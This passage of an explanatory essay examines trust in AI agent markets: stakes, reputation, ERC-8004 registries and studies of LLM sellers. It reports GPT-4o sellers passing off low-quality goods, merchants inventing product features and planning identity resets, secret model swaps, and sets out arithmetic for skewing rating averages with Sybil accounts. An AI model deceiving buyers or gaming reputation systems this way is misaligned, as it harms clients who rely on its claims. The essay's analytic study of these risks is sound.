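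The paper proves that, in the simple version of the model, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as *c* is lower than the fee. Otherwise, a large enough stake could cost an honest agent more than it earns, and theft might become attractive again. The paper leaves that case for later work.

A stake can also reduce the quality of honest work. In the model, an agent invests in quality to improve its ratings and attract more business. A stake makes each extra dollar of business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to invest. For the client in the example, a stake might stop the provider from selling the fifth bug but also make it less willing to spend money looking for one. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires. They also find that an agent's effort increases with the length of its record but falls as its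 ratings rise, because it then has less to gain.

### Sellers on eBay

How strongly a record deters cheating depends on how much better clients treat an agent that has one. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment that measured this. An established dealer in old postcards, who was on the research team and had a net score above 2,000, prepared matched pairs of lots. He randomly chose which lot of each pair to sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. He gave the same service under every name.

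Across 198 pairs, the established seller sold 63% of its lots under its usual name and 56% under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when the seller used its usual name, although the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to about 17%.

An 8% premium on a $50 bug hunt is $4. A provider that can freely return under a new name risks only this premium, not its whole $15 profit, because clients will still hire it as a newcomer. Skimming therefore stays profitable unless the provider expects at least nine more jobs, instead of three. Postcards are a poor guide to the price of bug reports, but in any market the deterrent is the gap between how clients treat an established agent and how they treat a new one. Friedman and Resnick's dues deliberately widen that gap.

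Resnick and colleagues also bought lots from three of the new sellers and left them one or two negative ratings. In 35 more pairs, these sellers did no worse than new sellers without negative ratings. The sample was small, and at the time eBay's auction pages showed only positive ratings minus negative ones, so buyers had to click through to see the negative ratings.

By contrast, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found a large response to negative ratings. When sellers received their first one, their weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. The results may differ partly because of what buyers could see. Resnick and colleagues note that in an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper, the percentage of negative ratings mattered only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

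Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. This fits the model, since a seller who is about to leave has no future income to protect. But sellers with poor reputations were also more likely to leave, so bad ratings may have caused some of the departures. Illness or a failing business could also explain both the poor service and the departure.

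### A market run by GPT-4o

Software agents may not respond to these incentives as people do. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality after paying. The market fixed all prices.

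In half of the conditions, sellers could also back a claim with a stake, called a warrant. If a seller staked a claim of high quality but delivered low-quality goods, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the seller's $8 stake.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
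| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Does so with a stake, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false staked claim with probability *p*, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 earned honestly when *p* exceeds one quarter.

Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. With ratings alone, sellers passed off an average of 45.8 low-quality items per run as high quality, or 13% of sales. When sellers could also back their claims with a stake, the average fell to 14.0, or 3% of sales. Total profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers also found less cheating with stakes.

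In further runs, the researchers posted a message to the sellers about financial pressure. The table gives the number of falsely advertised items sold per run, with the standard deviation across the five runs.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 ± 21.5 | 14.0 ± 9.4 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 ± 8.4 | 1.0 ± 2.2 |
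| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 ± 6.6 | 8.0 ± 7.8 |

Stakes made little difference when sellers believed they were in a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that thinner margins reduce the advantage of honesty. But prices in the simulation never changed, so the sellers must have been reacting to the price-war message rather than to lost income. Oddly, sellers under pressure cheated much less than those without it. They could talk to one another, which may explain the difference, but the design cannot separate the effect of talking from that of the message.

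Five runs are too few to estimate reliably how much these sellers cheat. In another set of runs with ratings alone, they listed an average of 131.6 falsely advertised items, almost three times the figure in the table.

The experiment is also weak evidence on whether reputation deters cheating, because bad ratings did not reduce sellers' sales. Buyers had $600 to spend in each round, and sellers could offer at most $270 worth of honestly labelled low-quality goods, the largest output the researchers considered when setting the budgets. Every item sold, whatever the seller's ratings. To maximize profit, a seller would have spent its whole budget on making nine low-quality items and sold them all as high quality, earning $54 per round, compared with $16 from selling four high-quality items honestly. The GPT-4o sellers cheated far less than this, even though their instructions gave profit as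 their sole objective. This may be because the instructions also said that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

The effect of stakes is also hard to attribute to calculation by sellers. Staking was voluntary, so a seller could have cheated without a stake and kept the full $6. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller would have done so in this market.

### What the sellers planned and what they did

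Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in every round of the market with ratings alone, without storing the questions in the sellers' memory. In every interview, sellers said they would switch to low quality in the final round to maximise profit. In 63.4% of interviews, they said they would drop a damaged identity and return with a clean one. In 43.4%, they planned to exploit the opening rounds, before buyers had any ratings.

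The wording of the questions probably raised these figures. The question about the final round asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation to be deleted, and one of the two possible answers mentioned maximising profit. The question about returning told sellers that they had many bad reviews because of their "past fraudulent behavior", whether or not they had ever cheated. The 63.4% therefore reflects what GPT-4o says it would do after being exposed for fraud, not how many sellers were planning to commit fraud.

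Sellers acted on some of these ideas. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, although a reset gained them nothing because everything sold. When only ratings were available, deception appeared more often in the last three rounds in the reasoning sellers wrote before acting, but there was no such rise when stakes were available. This resembles the pattern on eBay, but the model may have learned from the many texts about markets in its training data that sellers cheat at the end, without working out that cheating then is profitable.

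### Penalties based on complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a market where a lower reputation did reduce sales. Thirty merchant agents, each representing a real brand, wrote product listings over five or six rounds. Each merchant saw only some of a product's true features, and any feature it added counted as a fabrication if the full product record did not support it. The merchants ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash.

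Instructions to be honest did not work well. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features that merchants added were invented. Merchants had good reason to invent features, because when the same four models acted as buyers, each chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80% of the time.

The platform in this market cannot check the features and sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Yang and colleagues propose the following penalty on a merchant's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 to 1:

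penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a threshold that allows for mistaken complaints, and *c* sets the overall severity. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%. An honest merchant then loses nothing, while a merchant that draws complaints from 30% of buyers is penalized for the excess of 22.5 percentage points. The factor 1 + λ*r* increases the penalty per excess complaint for merchants with a high reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check trusted merchants' claims less carefully, so fewer of their lies lead to complaints. With their value of λ, about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with none.

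Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the Beta formula, 91% under a flat penalty, and 89% under a version of this rule without the threshold. Merchants that fabricated claims lost sales, so the penalty protected buyers even when it did not change what the merchants wrote.

The merchants themselves hardly reacted to the penalty. Yang and colleagues gave a neutral note at the same moments to merchants that faced the penalty and merchants that did not, and fabrication was almost the same in both groups. It fell only when the researchers replaced the neutral note with a different one. The new note, which did not mention honesty, appeared after a drop in the merchant's score. It contained a reminder to watch reputation and sales and a request to reconsider what might have reduced them.

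When the merchants also kept a memory of this lesson, the share of fabricated features fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models. Without the memory, merchants started fabricating features again once their scores recovered.

Every group that received the new note also suffered the penalty, so the comparison cannot show that the lost sales mattered as well as the text. It therefore doesn't establish what Yang and colleagues call self-interested honesty, in which merchants stop fabricating because it loses them sales. They also report that when a version of the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the wording of a reminder may have influenced these models more than the money did.

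The reasons the merchants gave were also a poor guide to their conduct. In another condition, the prompt explained in every round that fabrication leads to a lower reputation and fewer sales. Merchants facing the penalty then wrote about correcting themselves in 27% to 69% of cases, yet about half of the features they added were still fabricated. With the note, they wrote similar things but cut fabrication to between 6% and 31%.

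More capable agents might respond to a penalty without a reminder, but they might also be better at avoiding it. Yang and colleagues told their merchants to fabricate just enough to stay below the complaint threshold. The merchants misjudged the threshold, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and their reputations collapsed. A merchant that judged it perfectly would never incur a penalty, but could mislead only about 2% of buyers. That figure rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

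All five models in the two experiments came out in 2024 or 2025. Agents in late 2026 run on much stronger models, and repeating both experiments with them would be cheap. The most useful version would let ratings affect sales, leave out the reminders, and vary how much future business a merchant stands to lose. This would show whether merchants respond to future income, in which case they would cheat less as the amount at stake grows, or only to the wording of the prompt.

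### Whose future income?

Gatta and colleagues write of "the agent or the entity controlling it" and treat the two as having the same interests. In the bug hunt, the provider's operator receives the fees, owns the stake and decides when to shut the agent down. The language model receives none of the money, and a different copy of it may do the next job. β therefore measures the operator's patience.

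Reputation can still be useful because an operator whose sales fall can rewrite the agent's instructions, add the reminder note, pay for a better model or test reports before sending them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, no operator stepped in when a merchant's score fell, so the penalty may have a stronger effect in a real market than the weak one seen there.

An agent can also respond directly to its reputation if it can see its score and has instructions to protect it. But its instructions may not match its operator's interests. A provider agent told to maximise profit over ten jobs has a reason to cheat on the tenth, even if its operator hopes to use the same name for years. The operator could avoid this by telling the agent what a good record will be worth after the tenth job. Training an agent on its past profits is also risky, because it rewards any cheating that clients failed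 to notice.

The opposite mismatch is harder to fix. An operator that plans to close its business on Friday can instruct an otherwise honest agent on Thursday to copy every client's source code, and clients will see no sign of this in the agent's record beforehand. The operator may also be honest but unable to control the agent, perhaps because an attacker has hijacked it. The prospect of lost income then gives the operator a reason to improve its security, but does not deter the attacker.

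One way to discourage a final round of cheating is to let operators sell their agents' identifiers. An operator that is about to leave then has a reason to keep its record clean until the last day, because an identifier with a damaged record will sell for less. But the buyer gets a reputation it did not earn, and may want it precisely because clients will trust whoever holds it with something worth stealing. Holding the operator's stake for several months after its last job avoids this problem and gives clients time to discover that somebody sold the fifth bug, though every extra month makes honest work more expensive.

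## Can one mechanism do the work of the other two?

Suppose the provider's signed bug report is wrong. The signature still proves that a holder of the provider's key sent it, but doesn't help the client find the error. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* likewise says it can guarantee that a registration file belongs to a particular agent, but not that the agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

A verified legal identity helps more, because the client can sue. But the client must convince a court that the report was bad, so the client still needs to check its correctness later. Legal identity can therefore replace checking in advance only if the job is large enough to sue over and any faults are likely to be discovered.

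Suppose an agent nobody has heard of sends the client a formal proof that the program never reads outside its own memory. If the proof checker accepts it, the proof is as good as one from a famous company. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, make the same point about proofs in general, which don't require the parties to know each other's history. But if the source code appears on a public website the next day, the client has nobody to hold responsible. Attested hardware reduces this risk by hiding the code from the provider's staff, but the client then relies on a key that a named manufacturer put into the chip, so it still depends on the manufacturer's identity.

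A track record of 490 satisfied clients out of 500 suggests a success rate of about 98% for a job picked at random, but the rate may be much lower for the jobs most profitable to betray. Suppose one program in 100 contains a bug worth $5,000 to a criminal, and the provider sells those bugs but works carefully on everything else. Even if every robbed client complains, the provider's record shows 99% satisfaction, although it robs every client whose program contains a valuable bug. A longer record would only estimate the same average more precisely. Hu and Rong use the term "reputation milking" for building up trust in order to betray it when the stakes are highest.

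### What each one needs from the others

A track record depends on both identity and output verification. Without a lasting identifier, nobody can tell that the same provider did 500 jobs. The raters need identifiers too, or one operator can pose as all 500 clients.

Ratings are also more informative when somebody has verified the work. Suppose one provider's reports are sound 90% of the time and another's 50%, but clients misjudge one in five reports, whether sound or unsound. The providers' ratings are then 74% and 50% positive, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. A client needs roughly four times as many ratings to tell the two providers apart with the same confidence as if every report had been judged correctly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that each rating refer to a settled payment or an attested task. A payment shows only that somebody bought the work, so a link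 to a verified result is more useful.

A client can check a self-contained proof without a lasting identifier or a track record for the provider. The same is true of an input that crashes a program, since the client can run the program on it. Other checks depend more on identity and reputation. For example, a client that relies on a panel of reviewers has to know that the provider doesn't control them, and probably wants to see how accurate their past verdicts were.

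### A new model behind an old name

Even after all three mechanisms have worked, an agent can change in ways that its identity and reputation don't reveal. Ramil and colleagues describe an agent that registers a valid identifier, earns a high reputation and then secretly swaps its model. The key hasn't changed, so every signature still verifies, and the record still shows the old model's successes.

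In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover its language model. The reply was that services which depend on a particular model should verify it through re-execution or attestation, and that otherwise it was fine "to simply rely on reputation".

How well would that work? With 490 successes in 500 jobs, the Beta formula gives 491/502, or 97.8%. If the new model succeeds 80% of the time, the expected score after *n* more jobs is

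(491 + 0.8*n*) / (502 + *n*).

The provider's score stays above 95% for about 94 jobs. By then, about 19 clients have received bad reports, compared with two at the old success rate. The cautious client from the section on reputation, which requires a score of 86%, would keep hiring the provider for about 1,060 jobs and lose an average of $20 on each. Giving less weight to old jobs shortens the delay.

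| How the system weights past jobs | Score stays above 95% | Score stays above 86% |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs count equally | 94 jobs | About 1,060 jobs |
| Forgetting factor of 0.99 | 12 jobs | About 100 jobs |

If a provider switches models, an auditor who reruns a random one in 20 jobs would, on average, first check the new model's work on its 20th job, however long the provider's record. A single rerun can expose a very different model, but it doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse at finding bugs. The client needs a new record to judge that.

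Hu and Rong recommend reassessing trust whenever an agent gets new weights or a new owner, and putting the agent on probation after major updates. This is sensible, but it requires somebody to announce or detect the change.

### A new owner behind an old name

Operators may stay honest until their last day if they can sell their agents' names. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002) supports this idea with an economic model in which owners close to retirement have as much incentive to work hard as young ones when they can sell their firms' reputations.

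However, the good names did not necessarily go to good owners, because more able buyers in the 2002 model could not outbid less able ones. In the earlier model from *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999), a firm's only asset is its name. If clients cannot see changes of ownership, names always trade, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

The bug hunt suggests one reason. Suppose a buyer acquires the name with 490 successes and skims every program, so that half its reports fail. Its score stays above the cautious client's threshold for about 170 jobs, which earn it $8,330 at $49 per job. A careful buyer earning $15 per job would need about 555 jobs to make as much. The dishonest buyer may therefore be willing to pay more for the name, especially if it is impatient.

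Filipovich (2000) was more pessimistic about whether selling names discourages cheating at the end of a career. In several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and sometimes made them worse. All these results are theoretical and depend on each model's assumptions about what clients know.

A client may be able to rely on a bought name, but only if somebody also checks outputs. In *Identity Management and Tradable Reputation*, Xu, Chen and Whinston modelled a market with random audits, where sellers receive no payment for products that fail. Good sellers in the model find it easier to make an effort. With suitable audits and ratings, the market has an equilibrium in which reputations separate good sellers from bad ones, even though anyone can buy a reputation. More frequent audits can make up for a more lenient reputation system, and a stricter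 system can make up for less frequent audits.

ERC-8004 makes such sales easy. An agent's identity is a transferable token, and whoever owns it can edit the agent's registration file. Feedback is attached to the agent's number, so a buyer also gets the seller's ratings. The deployed version clears the agent's payment address on transfer. The ledger records the transfer, so a client can discover the sale by checking the ledger, unlike the clients in Tadelis's 1999 model. But in the 2002 model, society can be worse off when clients observe sales.

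Sellers can also avoid a visible transfer by handing over the private key or selling the company that owns the token. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* proposes binding an agent's identity to another token, whose owner then controls the agent. Selling that token transfers control without changing the ERC-8004 ownership record, so a client would have to look up the binding as well. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, which uses readable names as identities, states that a name's new owner inherits its existing trust relationships.

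Another Ethereum proposal would transfer the agent itself, including its encrypted model, memory and character, in a way that others can verify. The old record would then be better evidence of the agent's skill, but still weak evidence of the new owner's honesty.

### Six kinds of trust

Hu and Rong divide the ways agents can establish trust into six models. The table applies them to the bug hunt.

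| Trust model | Example | What the client still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Brief (an endorsement) | A laboratory certifies the provider | Whether the provider has changed since |
| Claim (a self-description) | The agent card offers expert bug-finding | Whether this is true |
| Proof | A proof checker accepts a proof about the program | Anything the proof doesn't cover |
| Stake | The provider deposits $100 | Whether cheating would earn it more than that |
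| Reputation | 490 of 500 clients were satisfied | Whether this job will be an exception |
| Constraint (limits on what the agent can do) | The agent works on a machine with no outside connection | Whether the report is any good |

The conclusion that no single mechanism is enough comes from comparing designs rather than from experiments. The comparison identifies the gap in each model but doesn't measure how often that gap causes losses.

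They recommend stricter requirements as the possible harm increases. Endorsements and claims are enough for harmless tasks such as public queries. Small, reversible payments call for signed authorisation, a small deposit and a minimal reputation. High-stakes actions need strong evidence, such as attested hardware, proofs or approval by several validators, and reputation can help rank candidates but never replace that evidence. A client with a valuable program should probably treat the bug hunt as high-stakes, even though the $50 payment alone would make it a small job, because nobody can reverse a leak of the source code.

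Constraint protects against a leak without relying on identity, output verification or reputation. If the provider's agent runs on the client's machine and only the client receives its report, the provider's operator never learns about the fifth bug. But the provider may refuse, because it would have to hand over its agent, perhaps including secret instructions or weights. Many agents also need a connection to a model that another company hosts. Hu and Rong warn that agents can escape from a faulty sandbox.

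### Can a large enough stake replace names and records?

A provider that deposits more than it could gain by cheating has a reason to be honest, even under a new name. If the client also receives the deposit when something goes wrong, the client has little reason to ask who the provider is or how it behaved in the past. The provider needs only a key that lasts until it gets its deposit back.

Stakes can sometimes replace identity binding and reputation, but they can't replace output verification, because somebody must still decide whether the provider cheated. One contributor to the ERC-8004 discussion argued that a simple deposit isn't secure enough for most applications without verification or a way to settle disputes.

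Deposits work well against model swaps, because a swap gains the provider little and a rerun can expose it. Selling the fifth bug for $5,000 is much harder to deter. If the client could prove the sale one time in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $50,000. At 5% annual interest, locking up that amount for a month costs about $208, or four times the price of the job.

Hu and Rong add that stakes work only if the agent cares about losing money. A rival who wants to sabotage the client's release might willingly give up $100, or even $50,000. Stakes can replace names and records if somebody can reliably prove cheating, an honest provider can afford a stake that covers the possible gain from cheating, and nobody is willing to lose the stake to cause damage.

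### When checking every output is cheap

If the client can check an output completely before paying, it loses only time by hiring a bad provider. Suppose the client wants a formal proof and 30% of providers can produce one. It can hire strangers one at a time, paying only for a valid proof, and will need 3.3 attempts on average. If each attempt takes an hour, a record that identifies a capable provider at the start saves the client a little over two hours.

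A client in a hurry could invite ten providers at once and pay the first to succeed, but this raises the price. If three of them are capable and equally fast, each wins one time in three. Careful work costs $35, so a capable provider will take part only if the prize exceeds $105. A reliable record would let the client hire a capable provider directly for $50.

Output verification is enough by itself for a public problem, such as proving a property of open-source software, if the client can wait and has stated the right property. The client then doesn't need to know the agent's name or track record. This is a realistic exception to the strong version of the three-way claim, that solving any two of the problems always leaves the third unsolved.

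The exception doesn't cover the client in the example, because its program is secret. Each failed attempt exposes the source code to another stranger, so hiring 3.3 providers instead of one increases the risk of a leak. The client also has no easy way to check for bugs that the report omits.

### One platform for everything

A marketplace operator can check who owns each agent, hold the payment, test the work, store the ratings and expel cheats. The client then has to trust one company instead of judging a stranger's certificates, proofs and references. That may well be the most practical arrangement for a $50 purchase.

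Hu and Rong find that A2A suits this setting. An organisation that knows the participants can restrict access to an approved list and keep full logs. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google, PayPal and others introduced, also started with approved participants. Hu and Rong object that such lists make it harder for newcomers to join and may concentrate power in the platforms.

The Agent Commerce Protocol is a platform that combines client and provider accounts with escrow and an optional evaluator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found 669 ratings on the Base blockchain that included an x402 payment reference as evidence of payment, and 668 of those references led to this platform's escrow account.

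But the platform paid providers at addresses that did not match any payment address registered under ERC-8004. An outsider could confirm that a payment had entered escrow but could not reliably tell which registered agent it was for, so the evidence was much less useful outside the platform.

A platform that provides all three mechanisms also can't use one in place of the others. It may verify an operator's passport correctly and still approve a bad report, and an agent's perfect record on the platform won't show that its operator has swapped the model. Bundling works when both sides accept the same platform and its checks are good. In an open system, agents may have no such platform in common.

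### Is three too few?

The provider also has to know whether the client agent is authorised to make the deal. The agent could have a verified owner, a perfect payment record and a valid request, but permission to spend only $20. None of the three mechanisms would necessarily reveal that limit.

Several designs therefore treat authority separately. Ramil and colleagues give delegation its own layer. A draft at the IETF separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust into five layers, and argues that current systems confuse them. A later contribution to the discussion of *ERC-8004* proposes a "mandate", through which a verified principal gives an agent authority with a time limit and a spending cap. The system checks the mandate before a transfer goes through. AP2 also uses signed mandates, although Hu and Rong point out that these prove the user's authorisation but not that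 the agent reasoned correctly.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes an identity that links an agent's operator, network address, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. This would be convenient for clients, but the combined information would still be several kinds of evidence. The operator may stay the same for years, while the spending limit can change within an hour, so a client that checks the operator's name still has to check whether the agent's current permission is valid.

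Intent is harder to assign to one of the three mechanisms. Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer shows a website which agent is requesting access, but not whether to grant it. The same problem arises after a client has checked a provider's permissions, because the provider may be entitled to read the source code and already plan to sell the fifth bug.

Authority can have its own mechanism because a principal can write it down and sign it. Nobody can sign a reliable statement of what an agent will decide later, especially if its operator can change its instructions during the job. The client can make a bad intention less profitable by requiring a stake, or less dangerous by restricting the agent's access, but it can't check the intention directly.

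## What happened when all three were built into one public registry?

ERC-8004 was meant to offer identity, reputation and output verification together, without a platform operator. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, attributes the proposal to authors from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the exchange Coinbase. The identity and reputation registries opened on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and on other blockchains within days. The validation registry was still missing from the official deployment in September.

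### Registering the bug-finder

To list its bug-finder, the provider's operator calls the identity registry's registration function, which creates a token numbered, say, 4,205 and gives it to the operator. The token number, the blockchain and the registry's address together form a unique identifier for the agent. The token points to a registration file, which contains the agent's name and description, the addresses where it accepts A2A or MCP requests, and the trust methods it supports. An agent that lists no trust methods uses the registry only so that clients can find it.

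The operator can name a separate wallet for payments, but only with a signature from that wallet, so the operator cannot claim a stranger's payment history. Nobody tests the agent's skill or checks who owns it.

### Leaving feedback

After the bug hunt, the client can send the reputation registry a number and up to two short labels called tags. It might send 87 with the tag "starred". The registry accepts almost any measurement. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, an independent build of the January 2026 version, gives as examples an uptime of 99.77%, stored as 9977 with two decimal places, and a trading loss of 3.2%, stored as −32 with one.

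The client can also link to a file that names the task and includes proof of an x402 payment. If the client later withdraws the rating, the ledger keeps the entry and marks it as revoked. Anyone can attach a reply, so the provider could show that it had refunded the $50.

The contract accepts ratings from anyone except the agent's owner and the owner's authorised operators. It computes no official score. Instead, a client supplies a list of reviewers, and the contract returns the average of their ratings for one tag or all tags.

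### Requesting a validation

In the design, the provider, not the client, starts a validation by naming a validator, linking to the material the validator needs, and recording a hash of that material. The validator might rerun the model, check a hardware attestation or verify a proof. It answers with a number from 0 to 100 and can add evidence or change the answer later.

The provider picks the validator, so it could pick a colluding one that always gives a score of 100. ChaosChain's version stops an agent from validating its own work, but the agent's operator could use a second address. The standard also leaves validators' stakes and penalties to each validation service. The client therefore has to decide which validators to trust, just as it does with reviewers.

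### Why providers no longer authorise feedback

Ethereum's first draft, from August 2025, required both the client and the provider to register. When the provider accepted a job, it authorised the client to leave feedback. The ledger recorded only this authorisation, and the client kept the rating in its own file. The provider could not withdraw the authorisation. A reply on Ethereum's discussion forum, apparently from one of the designers, explained that providers would otherwise have an incentive to withdraw it after every bad review.

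Ethereum's second draft, from around autumn 2025, moved the ratings onto the ledger and let unregistered clients submit them, although each client still needed a permission signed by the provider. The January 2026 version removed that requirement.

| | August 2025 | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rate an agent | Registered clients with the provider's authorisation | Any client with the provider's signed permission | Anyone except the agent's owner and operators |
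| Scale | Any whole number | 0 to 100 | Any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative |
| Where the rating is | The client's own file | The ledger | The ledger |

ChaosChain's list of the January changes does not mention the permission requirement, so the designers probably removed it in the last months of 2025. A participant in Ethereum's public discussion had argued that the requirement did not stop Sybil attacks and merely discouraged feedback, and the designers probably removed it for that reason. They had already conceded in the second draft that Sybil attacks remained possible.

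That argument is only half right. Requiring a provider's permission to rate it doesn't prevent self-praise, since the provider can authorise 40 invented clients. But it does prevent a rival that has never hired the provider from leaving a bad rating. The designers made that attack possible by dropping the permission requirement, and much more powerful by also dropping the 0–100 scale.

### Who registered

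*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the two working registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. The researchers collected every entry, downloaded the files each entry linked to, and added data on transaction fees and x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
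| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, had both a valid file and a service a client could try to contact. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file but no service. Among agents with a usable description, 77% used one of the 50 most common texts.

Bulk registration explains part of this. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total. Some bulk registration has a legitimate purpose. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. An operator may also reserve an identity before its agent is ready, but few of these reserved identities seem to be put to use later. On Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, more than 90% of the agents that added a file after registration did so within a day.

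The count of usable agents could be too high, because the researchers checked whether a file declared a service but not whether the service worked. It could also be too low, because they rejected any file whose type label did not exactly match the standard's. A quarter of the agents on Base had files that failed this check, and some of those agents may still work. On Ethereum, though, missing links alone rule out more than half of the agents.

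### Ratings without evidence of a deal

The three blockchains held 155,300 ratings. The researchers found neither a payment reference nor a link to an A2A task or MCP tool in the files attached to 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 100.0% on BNB Smart Chain and 99.3% on Base.

Evidence is optional, so a real client may not have attached any. The researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This check counts a payment to anyone, so it can include reviewers who never paid the agent they rated, but it misses clients who paid by an ordinary transfer or used a free service.

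Some honest ratings don't require a purchase. Common tags on Ethereum include "liveness" and "reachable", which a monitoring program can measure by contacting the agent. A user can learn from such a rating whether the bug-finder answers requests, but not whether it finds bugs.

The ratings also measure different things. On Base, 730 ratings above 100 were revenue figures. All 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" were 0, and all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" were 1. If the provider had one rating of 87 and one revenue entry of $560, its overall average would be 323.5. Filtering by tag would separate those two entries, but it doesn't help when reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the "review" tag apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible.

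### Does shared funding prove common control?

A new blockchain account usually needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. The researchers identified the account that first funded each reviewer. If that account was also a reviewer, they traced its first funder too. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
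|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Shared funding alone does not prove that accounts labelled "Sybil" belong to one operator. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may receive it from the same account. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. A marketplace that gives new users a few cents for fees would also link strangers. But an operator can avoid detection by funding each reviewer from a different source, so the true share of Sybils could be higher or lower than the table's figure.

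The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence of coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. The basic test excludes funding from smart contracts, so the researchers had to trace this group separately. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.

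The largest group of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain is harder to interpret. Its 20 members wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. One party almost certainly controlled them, but 73% of their scores were 70, which is odd if the aim was to promote an agent. The reviewers might have been part of an automated testing scheme.

Flagged ratings also had a mixed effect on scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. These figures cover only 164 and 154 agents, respectively.

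The reviewers' independence matters more to a client reading the scores than whether they meant to deceive. Even if the 20 reviewers were honest, their 21,863 ratings may reflect a single program's assessment.

### How to move an average

Suppose the provider has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the average to τ. If the attacker adds one rating *x*, the new average is (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

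*x* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

If an agent has ten ratings that average 70, a single rating of 290 (11 × 90 − 10 × 70) raises the average to 90. A long record offers no protection. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The contract accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, so its limit is too high to prevent these attacks.

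A ceiling *V* makes the attack slower. If the attacker adds *k* ratings of *V*, the average becomes (*nm* + *kV*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to τ and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*)/(*V* − τ),

rounded up to a whole number. In the same example with a ceiling of 100, the attacker needs 10 × 20/10 = 20 ratings. The median fee per rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base, so 20 ratings would cost $1.10 on Ethereum and about 5 cents on Base.

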